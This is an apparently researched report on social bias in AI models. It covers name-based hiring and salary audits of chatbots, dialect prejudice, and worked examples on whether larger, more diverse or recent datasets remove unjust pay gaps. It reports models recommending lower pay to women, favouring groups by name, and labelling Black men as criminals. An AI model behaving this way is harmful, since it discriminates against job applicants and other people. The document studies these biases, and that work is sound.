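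In the broadest comparison of models over time, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026 on about 6,000 real job postings. For each posting, the model answered yes or no to a telephone interview for applicants in pairs that differed only in name. GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest model, accepted only the applicant with a typically White name in 953 of 24,024 pairs, and only the applicant with a typically Black name in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points. A field experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) had found a racial gap of 1.6 points within American employers. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, by 1.92 points.

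Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and the other four showed no significant difference. Gao and colleagues reported results on sex for 12 of these models. Ten favoured women, by up to 5.80 points in Claude 3 Haiku, and the other two showed no significant difference.

Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training first pushed models past equal treatment and then, as methods improved, back towards it. This fits OpenAI's models, which went from favouring White names in 2023 to favouring Black names in 2024 and neither in 2026. But the researchers did not test the hypothesis, and only one of the 14 models dates from 2023. Release date also cannot fully explain the differences between models. Meta released Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B four months apart, yet the 8B model had the strongest preference for Black names in the study and the 70B model had no significant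 preference.

Three models appear both in this study and in the salary experiment by Born and colleagues. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash treated men and women almost alike in interview decisions, and Llama 3.3 70B favoured women, but all three recommended lower salaries to women. An employer who tested one of these models only on interview decisions could conclude that it was fair, or even biased against men, and then use it to set pay.

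Developers may have paid more attention to interviews than to pay. Choosing between two equally qualified applicants with different names is the standard test for discrimination, so developers have an obvious reason to train models to pass it. Bias in a salary figure for a woman is harder to notice unless someone asks the same question for a man. This explanation is plausible, but the companies do not publish enough about their training to check it.

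A test for race or sex alone can also miss bias against one group, such as Black men. An, Huang and colleagues (2025) had a GPT model score about 361,000 résumés for *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*. Keita and colleagues summarise the result as higher scores for women and lower scores for Black men. Suppose a model gives White men an average of 80, Black men 78, White women 82 and Black women 84. With equal numbers of men and women, White and Black applicants both average 81, so a test for race alone finds no difference, even though Black men score lowest.

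*Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026) found that models also differ from one another. On an index of inclusivity, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed significant gender differences in opposite directions, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 showed no significant difference. The index does not measure pay, so this result does not show that GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 give men and women the same salary advice.

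### Prejudice against a dialect

Dialect, like a name, can act as a proxy for race, so a model can discriminate even when the prompt doesn't mention race. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) compared how language models responded to writing in African American English and in Standard American English. The models suggested less prestigious jobs for people who wrote in African American English.

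That result concerns models available by 2024, and later models may respond differently. According to Keita and colleagues, Hofmann and colleagues also found that fairness instructions hid the bias at a surface level. A model can therefore learn to avoid open prejudice about a group while still treating that group's way of writing as a sign of lower status. Bai and colleagues (2025) similarly found that models that passed explicit tests for bias still followed stereotypes when they had to compare two candidates. The even-handed interview decisions of GPT-5.4-mini are good evidence about how it treats names on otherwise identical profiles, but much weaker evidence about how it would treat a cover letter in which the applicant's writing reveals where he or she grew up.

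### Tracing a gap to its source

An audit can show that a name causes a model's answers to change, because researchers change only the name and check whether the answers change systematically. It is harder to determine why the model responds to the name in that way.

Three hypothetical chatbots all advise men to ask for $100,000 and women to ask for $90,000 for the same job. The first learned from text in which women earned $10,000 less. The second learned from text in which pay was equal, but its raters preferred modest requests when the user was a woman. The third learned from negotiation guides that warn women that employers resent hard bargaining. An audit would find the same $10,000 gap in all three chatbots' advice, although only the first learned it from unequal pay.

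Born and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments cannot show whether the bias comes from the pretraining text, post-training, the hidden instructions that developers add to a conversation, or the way a program picks words from the model's probabilities. The models' priorities closely match the views of 500 Americans, but this does not narrow the possibilities much. People who associate parental leave with women could have passed that idea on through the text they wrote or through the answers they rated highly during post-training.

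Comparing the size of a gap with real pay does not help much either, because there is no single adjusted pay gap. The tenfold difference between Llama and Claude is more informative. The two models probably learned from broadly similar web text, though this is not publicly known. If so, something other than real pay must explain much of the difference.

*How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) compared gender bias in the training data of an early OLMo model with bias in the model's output before and after post-training. The researchers counted how often the names of 220 occupations appeared in the same sentence as words for men and words for women. In the training data, only 28 occupations appeared more often with words for women. On average, an occupation's split was 25 percentage points away from even, as in 75/25. In the pretrained model's output, the average distance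 grew to 35 points, then fell to 21 after training on sample answers. After further training on preferences between answers it was 25 points, but by then the model over-represented women in most occupations.

The post-training data offer a partial explanation. The sample answers still mentioned men more often in most fields, but they were more balanced than the pretraining text, with 61 percent of the words referring to men. In the preference data, the average imbalance was 20.4 percent in the rejected answers and 12.8 percent in the accepted ones. A model that learns to produce the accepted kind of answer could therefore learn to mention women more often, even if no rater was thinking about sex.

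Most of the shift towards women that Gadhia and colleagues found in OLMo 3 came early in post-training. The first stage, training on sample conversations, multiplied the odds that an invented worker was a woman by 2.31, compared with 3.14 after all the stages. In a separate test, where the prompt stated the worker's sex, post-training made stories about men considerably more varied at every stage. Stories about women became only slightly more varied after the first stage, and after the later stages their variety did not differ significantly from the pretrained model's. Post-training can therefore create a difference in treatment as well as reduce one.

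In both comparisons, the researchers gave the pretrained model the beginning of a text to continue, because a pretrained model does not reliably follow instructions, and gave the later versions a question or a request. Part of the change after pretraining could therefore come from the different prompts. This does not affect the comparison between the later versions of OLMo 3, which all got the same request.

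Neither study measured pay. If post-training had changed salary advice as it changed the stories, finished chatbots would probably recommend salaries for women at least as high as those for men. In the audits, they usually recommend lower salaries for women. Either post-training leaves this gap in place, or something in post-training helps create it.

The same trained model can produce gaps of different sizes depending on the prompt. When Keita and colleagues told the models to base the salary "on the name only", with the full résumé still in the prompt, the gap between men and women was larger in eight of the ten combinations of model and role. The instruction may have made the models rely more on the name, so this result is a poor guide to normal use, but it shows that the size of a gap does not depend on the training data alone. The direction can change too. When Karvonen and Marks (2025)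 added realistic context to hiring prompts, they found a bias of up to 12 percentage points in favour of Black and female candidates.

Open models allow a better test. Researchers could put the salary question to the pretrained version of OLMo 3 and to each later version, using a prompt that all of them can complete. If the gap were already there after pretraining, it would probably come from the pretraining text, whereas a gap that appeared only later would probably come from the sample answers or the preferences. Even a gap in the pretrained version could come from negotiation guides rather than from records of unequal pay. To tell these apart, researchers would have to train copies of a model on texts that differed only in the salaries they reported, and then ask each copy what salary a woman should request.

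## What a larger dataset corrects and what it leaves

A larger dataset corrects mistakes that come from having too few examples. The invented company did pay women less, so adding more of its payslips would not remove the gap from the data. Likewise, if a chatbot recommends lower salaries for women because its training text reports lower pay for them, more text of the same kind will not correct this.

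### Convergence on the wrong number

The argument has three premises:

1. The added records come from the same process as the existing ones.
2. As records from one process accumulate, an estimate of its average approaches the true average.
3. The averages that this process produces contain an unjust gap.

The estimate therefore approaches a figure that contains the unjust gap.

To put numbers on this, imagine that a huge employer pays everyone by the invented company's rules, and that an analyst estimates the pay gap from a random sample of n men and n women. The estimate will vary from sample to sample. Its standard error, which measures how far it typically lies from the true gap, is

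standard error = √($20,000² ÷ n + $20,000² ÷ n)

| People of each sex in the sample | Standard error | Range of the estimate in 95 percent of samples |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $2,828 | $4,460 to $15,540 |
| 10,000 | $283 | $9,450 to $10,550 |
| 1,000,000 | $28 | $9,945 to $10,055 |

Each hundredfold increase in sample size cuts the standard error to a tenth. The estimates cluster more tightly, but around $10,000 rather than zero.

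A very small sample can hide the gap by chance. With ten people of each sex, the standard error of the gap is about $8,900, and in roughly 13 percent of samples the women earn at least as much as the men on average. A model trained on one of those samples would not predict lower earnings for women, but such samples become rarer as the dataset grows.

The second premise is the law of large numbers, a theorem of probability, and the third is a moral judgment about pay. The first is the easiest to dispute, because datasets usually grow by adding new sources, which may have different averages. If half of the records came from an employer that paid men and women equally, the estimated gap would settle near $5,000, but the change would come from the content of the new records rather than their number.

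Large datasets are still useful. An analyst trying to prove that the employer pays women less can't distinguish a $10,000 gap from chance with a sample of ten men and ten women, but can with 10,000 of each.

### Error gaps that more data can close

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, make the best case for collecting more data. They define discrimination as a difference in prediction error between groups. Many fairness methods constrain a model until its errors are similar across groups, which can make it less accurate. Chen and her co-authors think this is hard to justify in a hospital, where a worse prediction can lead to a death. They argue that differences in error often come from inadequate data, and that in those cases collecting better data can improve both fairness and accuracy.

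They divide each group's average error into three parts:

error = noise + bias + variance

Noise is the error that would remain even if the model made the best possible use of the recorded features. Bias has a narrow technical meaning here, namely the error of a model that is too simple to fit the group, like a straight line drawn through a curve. Variance is the error that comes from the accident of which examples ended up in the training set. For squared errors the parts simply add up, and for yes-or-no predictions some of them carry weights. The error gap between groups 1 and 2 is then

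error gap = |(N₁ − N₂) + (B₁ − B₂) + (V₁ − V₂)|

where N, B and V stand for noise, bias and variance.

More examples reduce variance, and a more flexible model reduces bias. Reducing noise requires new facts about each person, but those facts can also act as proxies for group membership and widen the gap between groups in the model's outputs. Chen and colleagues prove that if two groups differ in noise, a model without additional information can equalize their errors only by predicting less accurately than it could for at least one group.

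Suppose another firm uses the invented company's pay rules but employs 1,000 men and only ten women. A model predicts each sex's average salary from the firm's records. The noise is the same for both sexes, because men's and women's salaries both have a standard deviation of $20,000. The variance is higher for women, because an average of ten salaries is less reliable than an average of 1,000. The table compares this firm with one that has a hundred times as many employees. As before, the typical error is the square root of the average squared error.

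| Records | Typical error for men | Typical error for women | Error gap | Average output gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 men, 10 women | $20,010 | $20,976 | $966 | $10,000 |
| 100,000 men, 1,000 women | $20,000 | $20,010 | $10 | $10,000 |

The larger dataset all but eliminates the error gap and does nothing to the output gap.

To estimate what further examples would be worth, Chen and colleagues fit a learning curve to each group's errors:

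error = αn^(−β) + δ

Here n is the number of training examples, α sets the size of the error that more examples can remove, β sets how quickly that error falls, and δ is the error that would remain with unlimited data. The squared errors in the pay example follow this curve exactly, with β equal to 1 and both α and δ equal to ($20,000)². With real data, δ is hard to estimate because the first term tends to dominate at realistic sample sizes.

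Chen and colleagues measure all of these errors against the recorded labels, and they state that historical bias in labels is outside the scope of their work. Their three experiments are still a good guide to when more data helps.

More data helped most with book reviews. The researchers predicted readers' ratings, from 1 to 5, from the text of 13,244 reviews on Goodreads. Only 18 percent of the reviews were of books by women, and the average squared error was 0.358 for women's books and 0.224 for men's. The fitted error curves levelled off at almost the same value, 0.0013 and 0.0011, which suggests that women's books were not inherently harder to predict. The researchers then kept the number of reviews of men's books at 1,939 and raised the number for women's books from a tenth of that to 1,939. The error for women's books fell well below the error for men's. Readers had given the two groups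 nearly identical average ratings, 4.088 for women and 4.092 for men, so the data contained almost no gap for a better model to reproduce.

In the second experiment, the team predicted which of 25,879 intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital would die there, using the notes that staff wrote in the first 48 hours. Errors fell for every ethnic group as the training set grew, and some of the differences between groups shrank. Cancer patients were an exception. The model was wrong about 12 percent of Hispanic cancer patients and 30 percent of those in the category "Other", and the researchers estimated that more records would not help. They recommended collecting laboratory results and fuller medical histories instead. The number of patients was only part of the problem, even though death is about as reliable as a label can be.

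The third experiment used the Adult census data, without the column for sex, to predict who earned more than $50,000. The model wrongly placed 45 percent of high-earning women below the threshold, compared with 39 percent of high-earning men. It also wrongly placed 11 percent of lower-earning men above the threshold, but only 3 percent of lower-earning women. Increasing the training set from 1,000 people to 10,000 cut the gap in missed high earners by 40 percent. Extrapolated to unlimited data, the fitted curves still left a gap of about 4 percentage points in missed high earners and about 8 points in lower earners placed above the threshold. The second gap was no smaller than the one the model already had.

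Eliminating the model's errors would have slightly widened the gap between its predictions for men and women. The error rates above imply that it placed about 27 percent of the men and 9 percent of the women over the threshold, a gap of about 18 points. The true figures were 31 percent and 11 percent, so a perfect model would have produced a gap of 20 points.

### When more labels make matters worse

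Li and colleagues used the same census data to test what collecting more labels does when the labels are biased. They assumed that men and women deserve high incomes equally often, so they changed the labels of randomly chosen women from below $50,000 to above it until the share of women above the threshold matched the share of men. They trained their models on the original labels only, then checked the predictions against both the original and the changed labels.

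The models chose their own training examples, a technique called active learning, which saves money when labels must be paid for. Each model started with five men and five women, then acquired labels one at a time, up to 200. The main results come from a strategy that selects examples expected to improve both the model's accuracy and its fairness between groups.

The model was more accurate for women than for men when measured against the original labels, and the difference shrank somewhat as more labels were added. It was less accurate for women when measured against the altered labels, and that difference grew. It also recognised a smaller share of the women who deserved a high income than of the men who did, and this gap widened too. A developer who had only the original labels would have thought the model was becoming fairer when it was becoming less fair.

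The convergence argument explains why the gap grew. A model that learned the altered labels perfectly would be right about every man, because the men's labels are the same in both versions. But the altered labels differ from the originals for 20 of every 100 women, so the model would be only 80 percent accurate for women and would find just 11 of every 31 whose original label was high income. A model trained on ten examples is too crude to reproduce the altered labels this closely, but each new label brings it closer.

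More data also did not remove bias from a model trained to detect offensive language. Li and colleagues took 1,471 tweets, each of which about ten crowd workers had marked as offensive or not. To create biased labels, they kept only one worker's label for each tweet, choosing the worker whose accuracy differed most between African American English and other tweets. As a better standard, they used an earlier majority vote by workers who had been told to consider context. The model started with ten tweets and added ten more in each of 60 rounds. Judged by the biased labels, it was more accurate on African American English than on other tweets, and the gap was shrinking, but judged by the majority vote, it was less accurate on African American English, and the gap was growing.

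Strategies meant to help the disadvantaged group can backfire when the labels are biased. Adaptive sampling, one of the strategies tested, collects extra examples from whichever group the model predicts less well. On the census data, the biased labels made men appear to be the group in need of help. Comparing strategies didn't solve the problem either, because the one that looked fairest by the original labels was the least fair by the altered ones.

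These experiments show that more data can make matters worse, but not that it usually does. The tweet experiment was a deliberate worst case. In the census experiment, the researchers changed the labels of randomly chosen women and do not claim that the result measures what anyone deserved. The training sets were also tiny, although performance had levelled off by the time collection stopped.

### From one billion images to 100 billion

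*Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger test at Google DeepMind. The researchers collected 100 billion images from the web, along with the text that accompanied them, and trained models to match images with text. Such a model can label a new picture by finding the description that fits it best.

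The design nearly satisfies the first premise of the convergence argument. The smaller datasets, of 1 billion and 10 billion images, were random samples of the largest one, so they differed from it almost only in size. Every model processed 100 billion examples in total, which required 100 passes through the smallest dataset. Any difference between the models should therefore come from the number of distinct examples, not from longer training.

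The table gives results for the largest of the three models. Dollar Street contains photographs of household items from homes at different income levels, and GeoDE contains photographs of objects from six world regions.

| Measure | 1 billion images | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in recognising objects (ImageNet) | 29.6% | 25.6% | 24.9% |
| Errors in locating where a photo comes from (Dollar Street) | 64.6% | 59.1% | 53.7% |
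| Errors in recognising landmarks worldwide | 48.1% | 40.1% | 38.8% |
| "Male" chosen over "Female" for a random image | 86.8% | 85.0% | 86.6% |
| Largest accuracy gap between income groups (Dollar Street) | 32.2 points | 33.0 points | 32.1 points |
| Largest accuracy gap between regions (GeoDE) | 3.6 points | 3.0 points | 2.7 points |

Increasing the dataset from 10 billion to 100 billion images brought a statistically significant improvement in recognition on the tests of cultural diversity, but no significant difference on the standard Western tests. A good explanation is that a larger sample from the same source gives the model more examples of rare things to learn from. Telugu, for example, has many millions of speakers in India but accounts for less than 0.04 percent of the web text, so a small sample contains little of it.

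At every dataset size, the largest model chose "Male" over "Female" for about 85 percent of random ImageNet pictures, which mostly show animals and objects. Across the three models, the figure ranged from 83.2 to 88.2 percent with 1 billion training images and from 85.2 to 86.6 percent with 100 billion. The range would narrow like this if the models were converging on one value, though three models are too few to be sure.

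Training on 100 billion images instead of 10 billion also left job stereotypes about as strong. Wang and colleagues measured these by giving the models portraits of men and women and a choice of two occupations, such as secretary or manager, or nurse or doctor.

Wang and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that the largest dataset reduced error gaps. In GeoDE, the gap between the best and worst regions was 0.3 to 0.9 points smaller with 100 billion images than with 1 billion in all three models. In the smallest model, it shrank only because accuracy fell more in Europe than in Africa. In Dollar Street, the gap between income groups shrank by 3.5 points in the smallest model, grew by 0.7 in the middle one and stayed the same in the largest. With 100 billion images, the largest model recognised 34 percent of the items from the poorest homes and 66 percent of those from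 the richest, each less than two points higher than with 1 billion.

Text models seem to behave similarly. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, measured stereotypes at more than 780 points during the training of various language models. Their tests pair a stereotyped sentence with a counterpart, such as one calling Italians lazy and one calling them diligent, and measure the share of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence the higher probability. In OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, this share rose most sharply in the first 6.8 percent of pretraining, then stayed roughly level while the model processed almost 14 times as much text again.

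The model also tended to favour a stereotyped sentence more strongly when the words of the stereotype appeared together unusually often in the training text. This relationship did not exist before training, and it became statistically significant within the first 2,000 steps. Chance in training had only a small effect on the overall scores. Across ten versions of another model, Pythia 410M, which differed only in their random seed, the standard deviation of the overall score was about one percentage point. Scores for individual categories varied more, with a difference of up to 19 points between versions for stereotypes about physical appearance.

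### When a larger dataset also has different content

Other comparisons give more dramatic results, but their datasets differed in content as well as size. *On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) compared two image-text models with the same architecture. One was trained on LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned images, and the other on LAION-2B-en, which has about 2 billion. Both models labelled standardised portraits of 597 people, all in the same grey T-shirt. They had to choose one of eight labels for each portrait: "human being", four labels for animals, "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person".

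| Result | Model trained on 400 million images | Model trained on 2 billion images |
|---|---|---|
| All portraits labelled "human being" | 18.6% | 9.4% |
| Black men labelled "criminal" | 14.0% | 77.4% |
| Black women labelled "criminal" | 21.2% | 41.3% |

The second model was 1.5 points more accurate on ImageNet, the standard test, so anyone who used that test to choose between the two would have picked the model that classified most Black men as criminals.

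The larger collection was also filtered less strictly. Its creators kept an image only if a program rated its caption as a close enough match, and they lowered the required score from 0.30 for the smaller collection to 0.28 for the larger one. Birhane and colleagues found that the share of captions a hate-speech detector flagged rose from about 0.30 to 0.34 percent. They suggest that the expansion drew on worse parts of the web and that the lower threshold may have contributed. Their result is therefore good evidence that expanding a dataset carelessly can do harm, but weak evidence about the effect of size itself. It also rests on a single pair of models.

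The choice of labels also matters. *DataComp* (2023), which introduced another large image-text collection, reports a similar test. Its models classed human faces as non-human in at most 0.1 percent of cases for any group. One version of the test included labels that combined race and gender, which gave the models more plausible descriptions of a person to choose from. The models had also trained on images with blurred faces. They still made other mistakes about people, such as classifying about a fifth of Black men in one collection as women.

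A much broader comparison favours large datasets. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 public models trained on 24 datasets, which ranged from 13 million to 12.8 billion examples. It measured worst-group accuracy, which is a model's accuracy on the group it handles worst. One task was to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Most of the blond people in them are women, so a model that uses sex as a shortcut will fail on blond men. The other task was to tell city cars from country cars when the background and a nearby object, such as a cow, might be misleading.

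Models trained on more data tended to have better worst-group accuracy. The rank correlation was 0.57 for hair and 0.41 for cars, where 1 would mean that the two orderings matched exactly. The models also differed in many other ways, and how the data was selected mattered a great deal. Models trained on a carefully filtered collection of about 2 billion examples averaged 78.7 percent worst-group accuracy on cars, compared with 54.1 percent for an unfiltered collection of 2.5 billion. But filtering does not always help. When Wang and colleagues kept only images that closely matched their text, the models did better on Western tests and worse on cultural diversity.

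The results for hair colour and for "Male" differ mainly because only the question about hair colour has a correct answer. A photograph shows whether a man is blond, and captions that mention his hair are usually right. If a model uses sex as a shortcut for hair colour, training penalises its errors on captions of blond men, and a larger dataset contains more of those captions. Adding pictures of igloos and captions in Telugu helps in the same way. But no caption could establish whether a picture of a teapot is male or female, or whether a stranger's face belongs to a secretary or a manager. The model's choice then depends on which words and images tend to go together, and more examples only make its estimate of that tendency more precise.

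A larger dataset corrects an error only if a correct answer exists and appears in the data often enough to outweigh competing associations. "Human being" is the correct label for every portrait in Birhane and colleagues' test, but people rarely caption portraits with those words. The training data may therefore have done little to make the models favour that label, however many examples they contained.

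More payroll records from the invented company will therefore improve a forecast of what it pays, but advice about what salary to request will become more consistent without becoming fairer.

### Larger models

Developers often enlarge the model and the dataset together, so the effect of one is easily mistaken for the effect of the other. A larger model has more adjustable numbers and can fit more complicated patterns. Sarridis and colleagues separated the two as far as public models allowed. Model size correlated at 0.68 with accuracy on ImageNet, at 0.48 with worst-group accuracy on hair colour, and at a negligible 0.05 with worst-group accuracy on cars. They also made 26 comparisons between models that differed in size but shared the same training data and design. On average, the larger model scored 2.6 points higher on ImageNet, but its worst-group accuracy was 0.6 points lower on hair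 colour and 4.2 points lower on cars. The results for cars varied widely and split almost evenly between gains and losses, so the average is a poor guide to how a larger model will perform in any one case.

Bias in chatbots that accept images shows no steady trend with model size either. Hirota, Boone and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models*, attached a photograph of a supposed user to a request for a story about an imaginary person. They scored how much the characters' jobs and other traits differed between male and female users, from 0 (no difference) to 100. In the LLaVA-1.6 family, the score fell from 47.8 in the smallest version to 24.4 in the largest. In Qwen2.5-VL it rose from 27.3 to 35.1, and in InternVL3.5 it rose from 41.2 to 48.0, then fell to 28.4.

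In *Effects of Model Scale and Quantization on Social Bias and Abstention in Question Answering*, Paxton, Wuraola and Thakker (2026) asked language models questions about people from different social groups. Larger models answered more accurately. In the Qwen3 family, for example, accuracy rose from 49 percent in the smallest version to 89 percent in the largest. But the rate of biased answers followed no simple trend with size. This rate is also hard to interpret, because a model can lower it by answering "unknown" more often. When the researchers compressed the models to save memory, 26 of the 50 resulting versions gave fewer biased answers, but 20 of those also answered "unknown" more often when the accompanying text contained the answer.

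In *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models about one person at a time, such as whether a school should hire Mary, and also made them choose between two people, such as Mary and James. The models showed much stronger preferences when they had to choose, and these preferences grew with model size. Most models favoured women when choosing who should get some benefit, so the preferences did not always favour the traditionally advantaged group.

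Telling the models to reason step by step made the forced choices more biased. But when the prompt contained enough information to work out the right answer, the two formats no longer differed significantly. Marcuzzi and colleagues therefore attribute the difference mainly to missing information. A request for salary advice that gives only a job, a city and a candidate's sex has the same problem, because those details don't determine the right figure.

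## What a more diverse or balanced dataset corrects and what it leaves

If more of the same records cannot remove an unjust gap, an alternative is to use different ones. "Diversifying" a dataset can mean at least four things: adding people from groups it lacks, adding countries or languages, keeping only recent records, or balancing it so that each group appears equally often with each outcome. Adding missing groups has corrected some serious errors, but at the invented company only balancing would keep a model from learning that women earn less.

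### Faces that software misread

The best-known success is in face analysis. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial programs that classify people in photographs as men or women. They found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6 percent of one standard collection of test faces and 86.2 percent of another, so a program could fail on darker skin and still score well. They therefore built a test set balanced by sex and skin type. The programs misclassified up to 34.7 percent of the darker-skinned women in it, but at most 0.8 percent of the lighter-skinned men.

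Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which made the programs, all released new versions within seven months. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test and found that the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, depending on the company. The gap in error rates between the best and worst groups fell from 20.8 to 1.5 points at Microsoft and from 34.4 to 16.7 points at IBM. Amazon's program, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified 31.4 percent of the darker-skinned women.

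Wider data probably accounts for much of the improvement, but not all of it. Microsoft said it had expanded its training and test data, collected new pictures with attention to skin tone, sex and age, and improved the classifier itself. The companies did not publish enough to show how much each change contributed.

Bahiru, Sinshaw and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the data in a smaller test, reported in *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms* (2025). They trained the same type of classifier on two existing face datasets, UTKFace and FairFace, and on BalancedFace, a new dataset that combines the two and fills in missing ages and ethnic groups.

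| Correctly classified | UTKFace | FairFace | BalancedFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 55.0% | 65.0% | 72.1% |
| White women | 83.0% | 79.2% | 78.5% |
| Black men | 92.5% | 75.8% | 73.5% |
| White men | 80.1% | 74.7% | 76.0% |

The gap between white and Black women shrank from 28 points to about 6. Overall accuracy was slightly lower, and results became more equal partly because they got worse for other groups, especially Black men. The team also tested each classifier on pictures held out from its own collection, so the three tests may have differed in difficulty.

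More faces could help because, as with hair colour, the correct answer was not in dispute, and the labels on the added photographs contradicted the programs' mistakes. *Mirror, Mirror, on the Wall, Who's the Fairest of Them All?* (Xiang, 2024) describes a similar case in Boston, where an app used phones' motion sensors to find potholes. People in poorer neighbourhoods were less likely to own smartphones, so the app recorded too few potholes there. More phones in those streets would have corrected the count, because the potholes existed whether or not anyone recorded them.

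Software that decides whether two photographs show the same person has been harder to fix. In 2019 NIST, the American standards agency, reported that most such programs differed in accuracy between demographic groups. Singal (2026) reports in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that the differences remain in the agency's latest results. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, testers found that the tool British police use to search a national collection of faces produced false matches, at a lower setting, for 0.04 percent of white subjects, 4 percent of Asian subjects and 5.5 percent of Black subjects. The Home Office has since bought a new algorithm, which it says has no statistically significant bias.

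The ICO, the British data regulator, calls the fault in the police tool "historical bias" in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). In this report's terms it is an error gap, because two photographs either show the same person or they don't. Better data could in principle help close it.

Collecting such data is difficult. Xiang gives the example of Diversity in Faces, a collection IBM released in 2018 so that researchers could check their models for bias. IBM had taken the pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr. It was sued under an Illinois law on biometric data because the people in them had not given informed consent, and it withdrew the collection. Recruiting and paying people around the world avoids that problem, but can cost too much for smaller companies when a model needs billions of images.

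Xiang compares a model trained on a perfectly representative dataset to an accurate mirror, but even an accurate mirror may reflect an unjust society.

### Adding women to the payroll

A woman's payslip from the invented company confirms the prediction that women earn less. Suppose the company has 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and an analyst adds the records of another 1,000 women paid by the same rules. The women's average stays at $90,000, so a model that uses sex still predicts $10,000 less for women than for men.

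A model that does not use sex changes, but in an unhelpful direction. If it has no other features, it predicts the overall average for everyone, which falls from $95,000 to

(1,000 × $100,000 + 2,000 × $90,000) ÷ 3,000 ≈ $93,330

Adding women to the data has lowered the model's figure for every woman and every man. Much the same happens if the model's inputs include whether each employee has taken a career break, which 60 percent of the women and 10 percent of the men have.

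| Prediction | 1,000 men and 1,000 women | 1,000 men and 2,000 women |
|---|---|---|
| No features: everyone | $95,000 | $93,330 |
| Career break only: women's average | $93,630 | $92,580 |
| Career break only: men's average | $96,370 | $94,840 |
| Career break only: output gap | $2,750 | $2,260 |
| Sex included: output gap | $10,000 | $10,000 |

In the model that uses career breaks, women's predicted pay falls by $1,050, and the output gap narrows by about $490 only because men's predicted pay falls by more. Any employee is now more likely to be a woman, so the model moves everyone's predicted pay closer to women's pay.

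Adding women to the data does help when a firm employed only ten, because ten salaries give a poor estimate of the average. The analyst could also add only women who earn more than, say, $100,000. That would narrow the gap because of the salaries chosen, not the number of women added, so it is a form of balancing.

### Adding countries and languages

Women earn less than men on the usual measures in most countries. In Australia in 2019, the raw gap was 15.5 percent of base salary, or 20.8 percent with other payments included, according to the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Historical bias in AI systems* (2020). There are exceptions, such as Luxembourg, where women's average hourly pay was slightly higher than men's in 2023, according to Eurostat. Even a raw gap of zero does not prove equal treatment, because if few women with low earning power have jobs, the high average pay of the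 women who do work can conceal underpayment.

When men and women come from each country in the same proportions, the gap in a combined dataset is a weighted average of the national gaps:

combined gap = w₁ × g₁ + w₂ × g₂ + …

Here g₁ is the gap in the first country, in dollars, and w₁ is that country's share of the records. The weights are positive and add up to one, so the combined gap lies between the smallest and the largest national gap. If men earn more in every country, the combined gap is above zero whatever the weights are.

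However, uneven proportions can hide the gap. Suppose men earn $100,000 and women $90,000 in a rich country, and men earn $60,000 and women $50,000 in a poorer one. A dataset with 500 men from each country, but 750 women from the rich country and 250 from the poorer one, gives an average of $80,000 for both sexes. A model that uses only sex will predict the same pay for men and women. Once the developer adds a column for the country, or something that reveals it, such as the currency, the model will predict $10,000 less for women in both countries.

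Researchers who study the effect of adding languages to a chatbot's training text usually measure stereotypes rather than dollars. *Social Bias in Multilingual Language Models* (Gamboa, Feng and Lee, 2025) reviewed 106 papers published up to the end of 2024 and concluded that multilingual models show the same social bias as models that process English. Learning from several languages evidently does not remove stereotypes that many of them share.

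It is harder to say whether the biases are the same. A third of the papers adapted an existing test to another language, and another quarter combined adapted and original material. Many of the adapted tests started from American stereotypes, so they can show that an American stereotype also appears in Hindi but may miss prejudice about caste. Some widely spoken languages, including Hausa and Javanese, had no tests at all. Gamboa and colleagues also found that this research seldom tests remedies for the bias it measures.

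Adding data from more countries still helps. Google DeepMind's study of 100 billion images found that extra data helped models to recognise less common cultures, and Xiang gives the example of soap, which looks different in different parts of the world. A model trained on photographs of Kenyan soap can learn what it looks like, but a model trained on Kenyan payslips learns what Kenyan employers pay, including any discrimination in those wages.

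### Using only recent records

Old records can make a gap look larger than it is now. The Australian Human Rights Commission uses "historical bias" to mean data that no longer reflect current reality, a narrower sense than most researchers use. It illustrates the problem with a fictional company that uses income to choose its customers. With data from 2015, the company's system wrongly rejects three of 20 women, and with data from 2017 it rejects two. With only the latest data, it rejects one woman and one man because it has too few records to judge anyone well.

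To see the size of this trade-off at the invented company, suppose women's pay has been catching up with men's by $1,000 a year, narrowing the gap from $14,000 four years ago to $10,000 now. An analyst estimating the current gap samples the same number of men and women from each of the five years. Combining all five years gives the analyst five times as many records as the latest year alone, but the average gap in those records is $12,000, which is $2,000 too high.

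| Sample from each year | Typical error, latest year only | Typical error, all five years |
|---|---|---|
| 100 men and 100 women | $2,830 | $2,370 |
| 1,000 men and 1,000 women | $890 | $2,040 |

With the small sample, including the old records improves the estimate on balance. Once the sample exceeds 160 men and 160 women a year, the latest year alone gives a better estimate.

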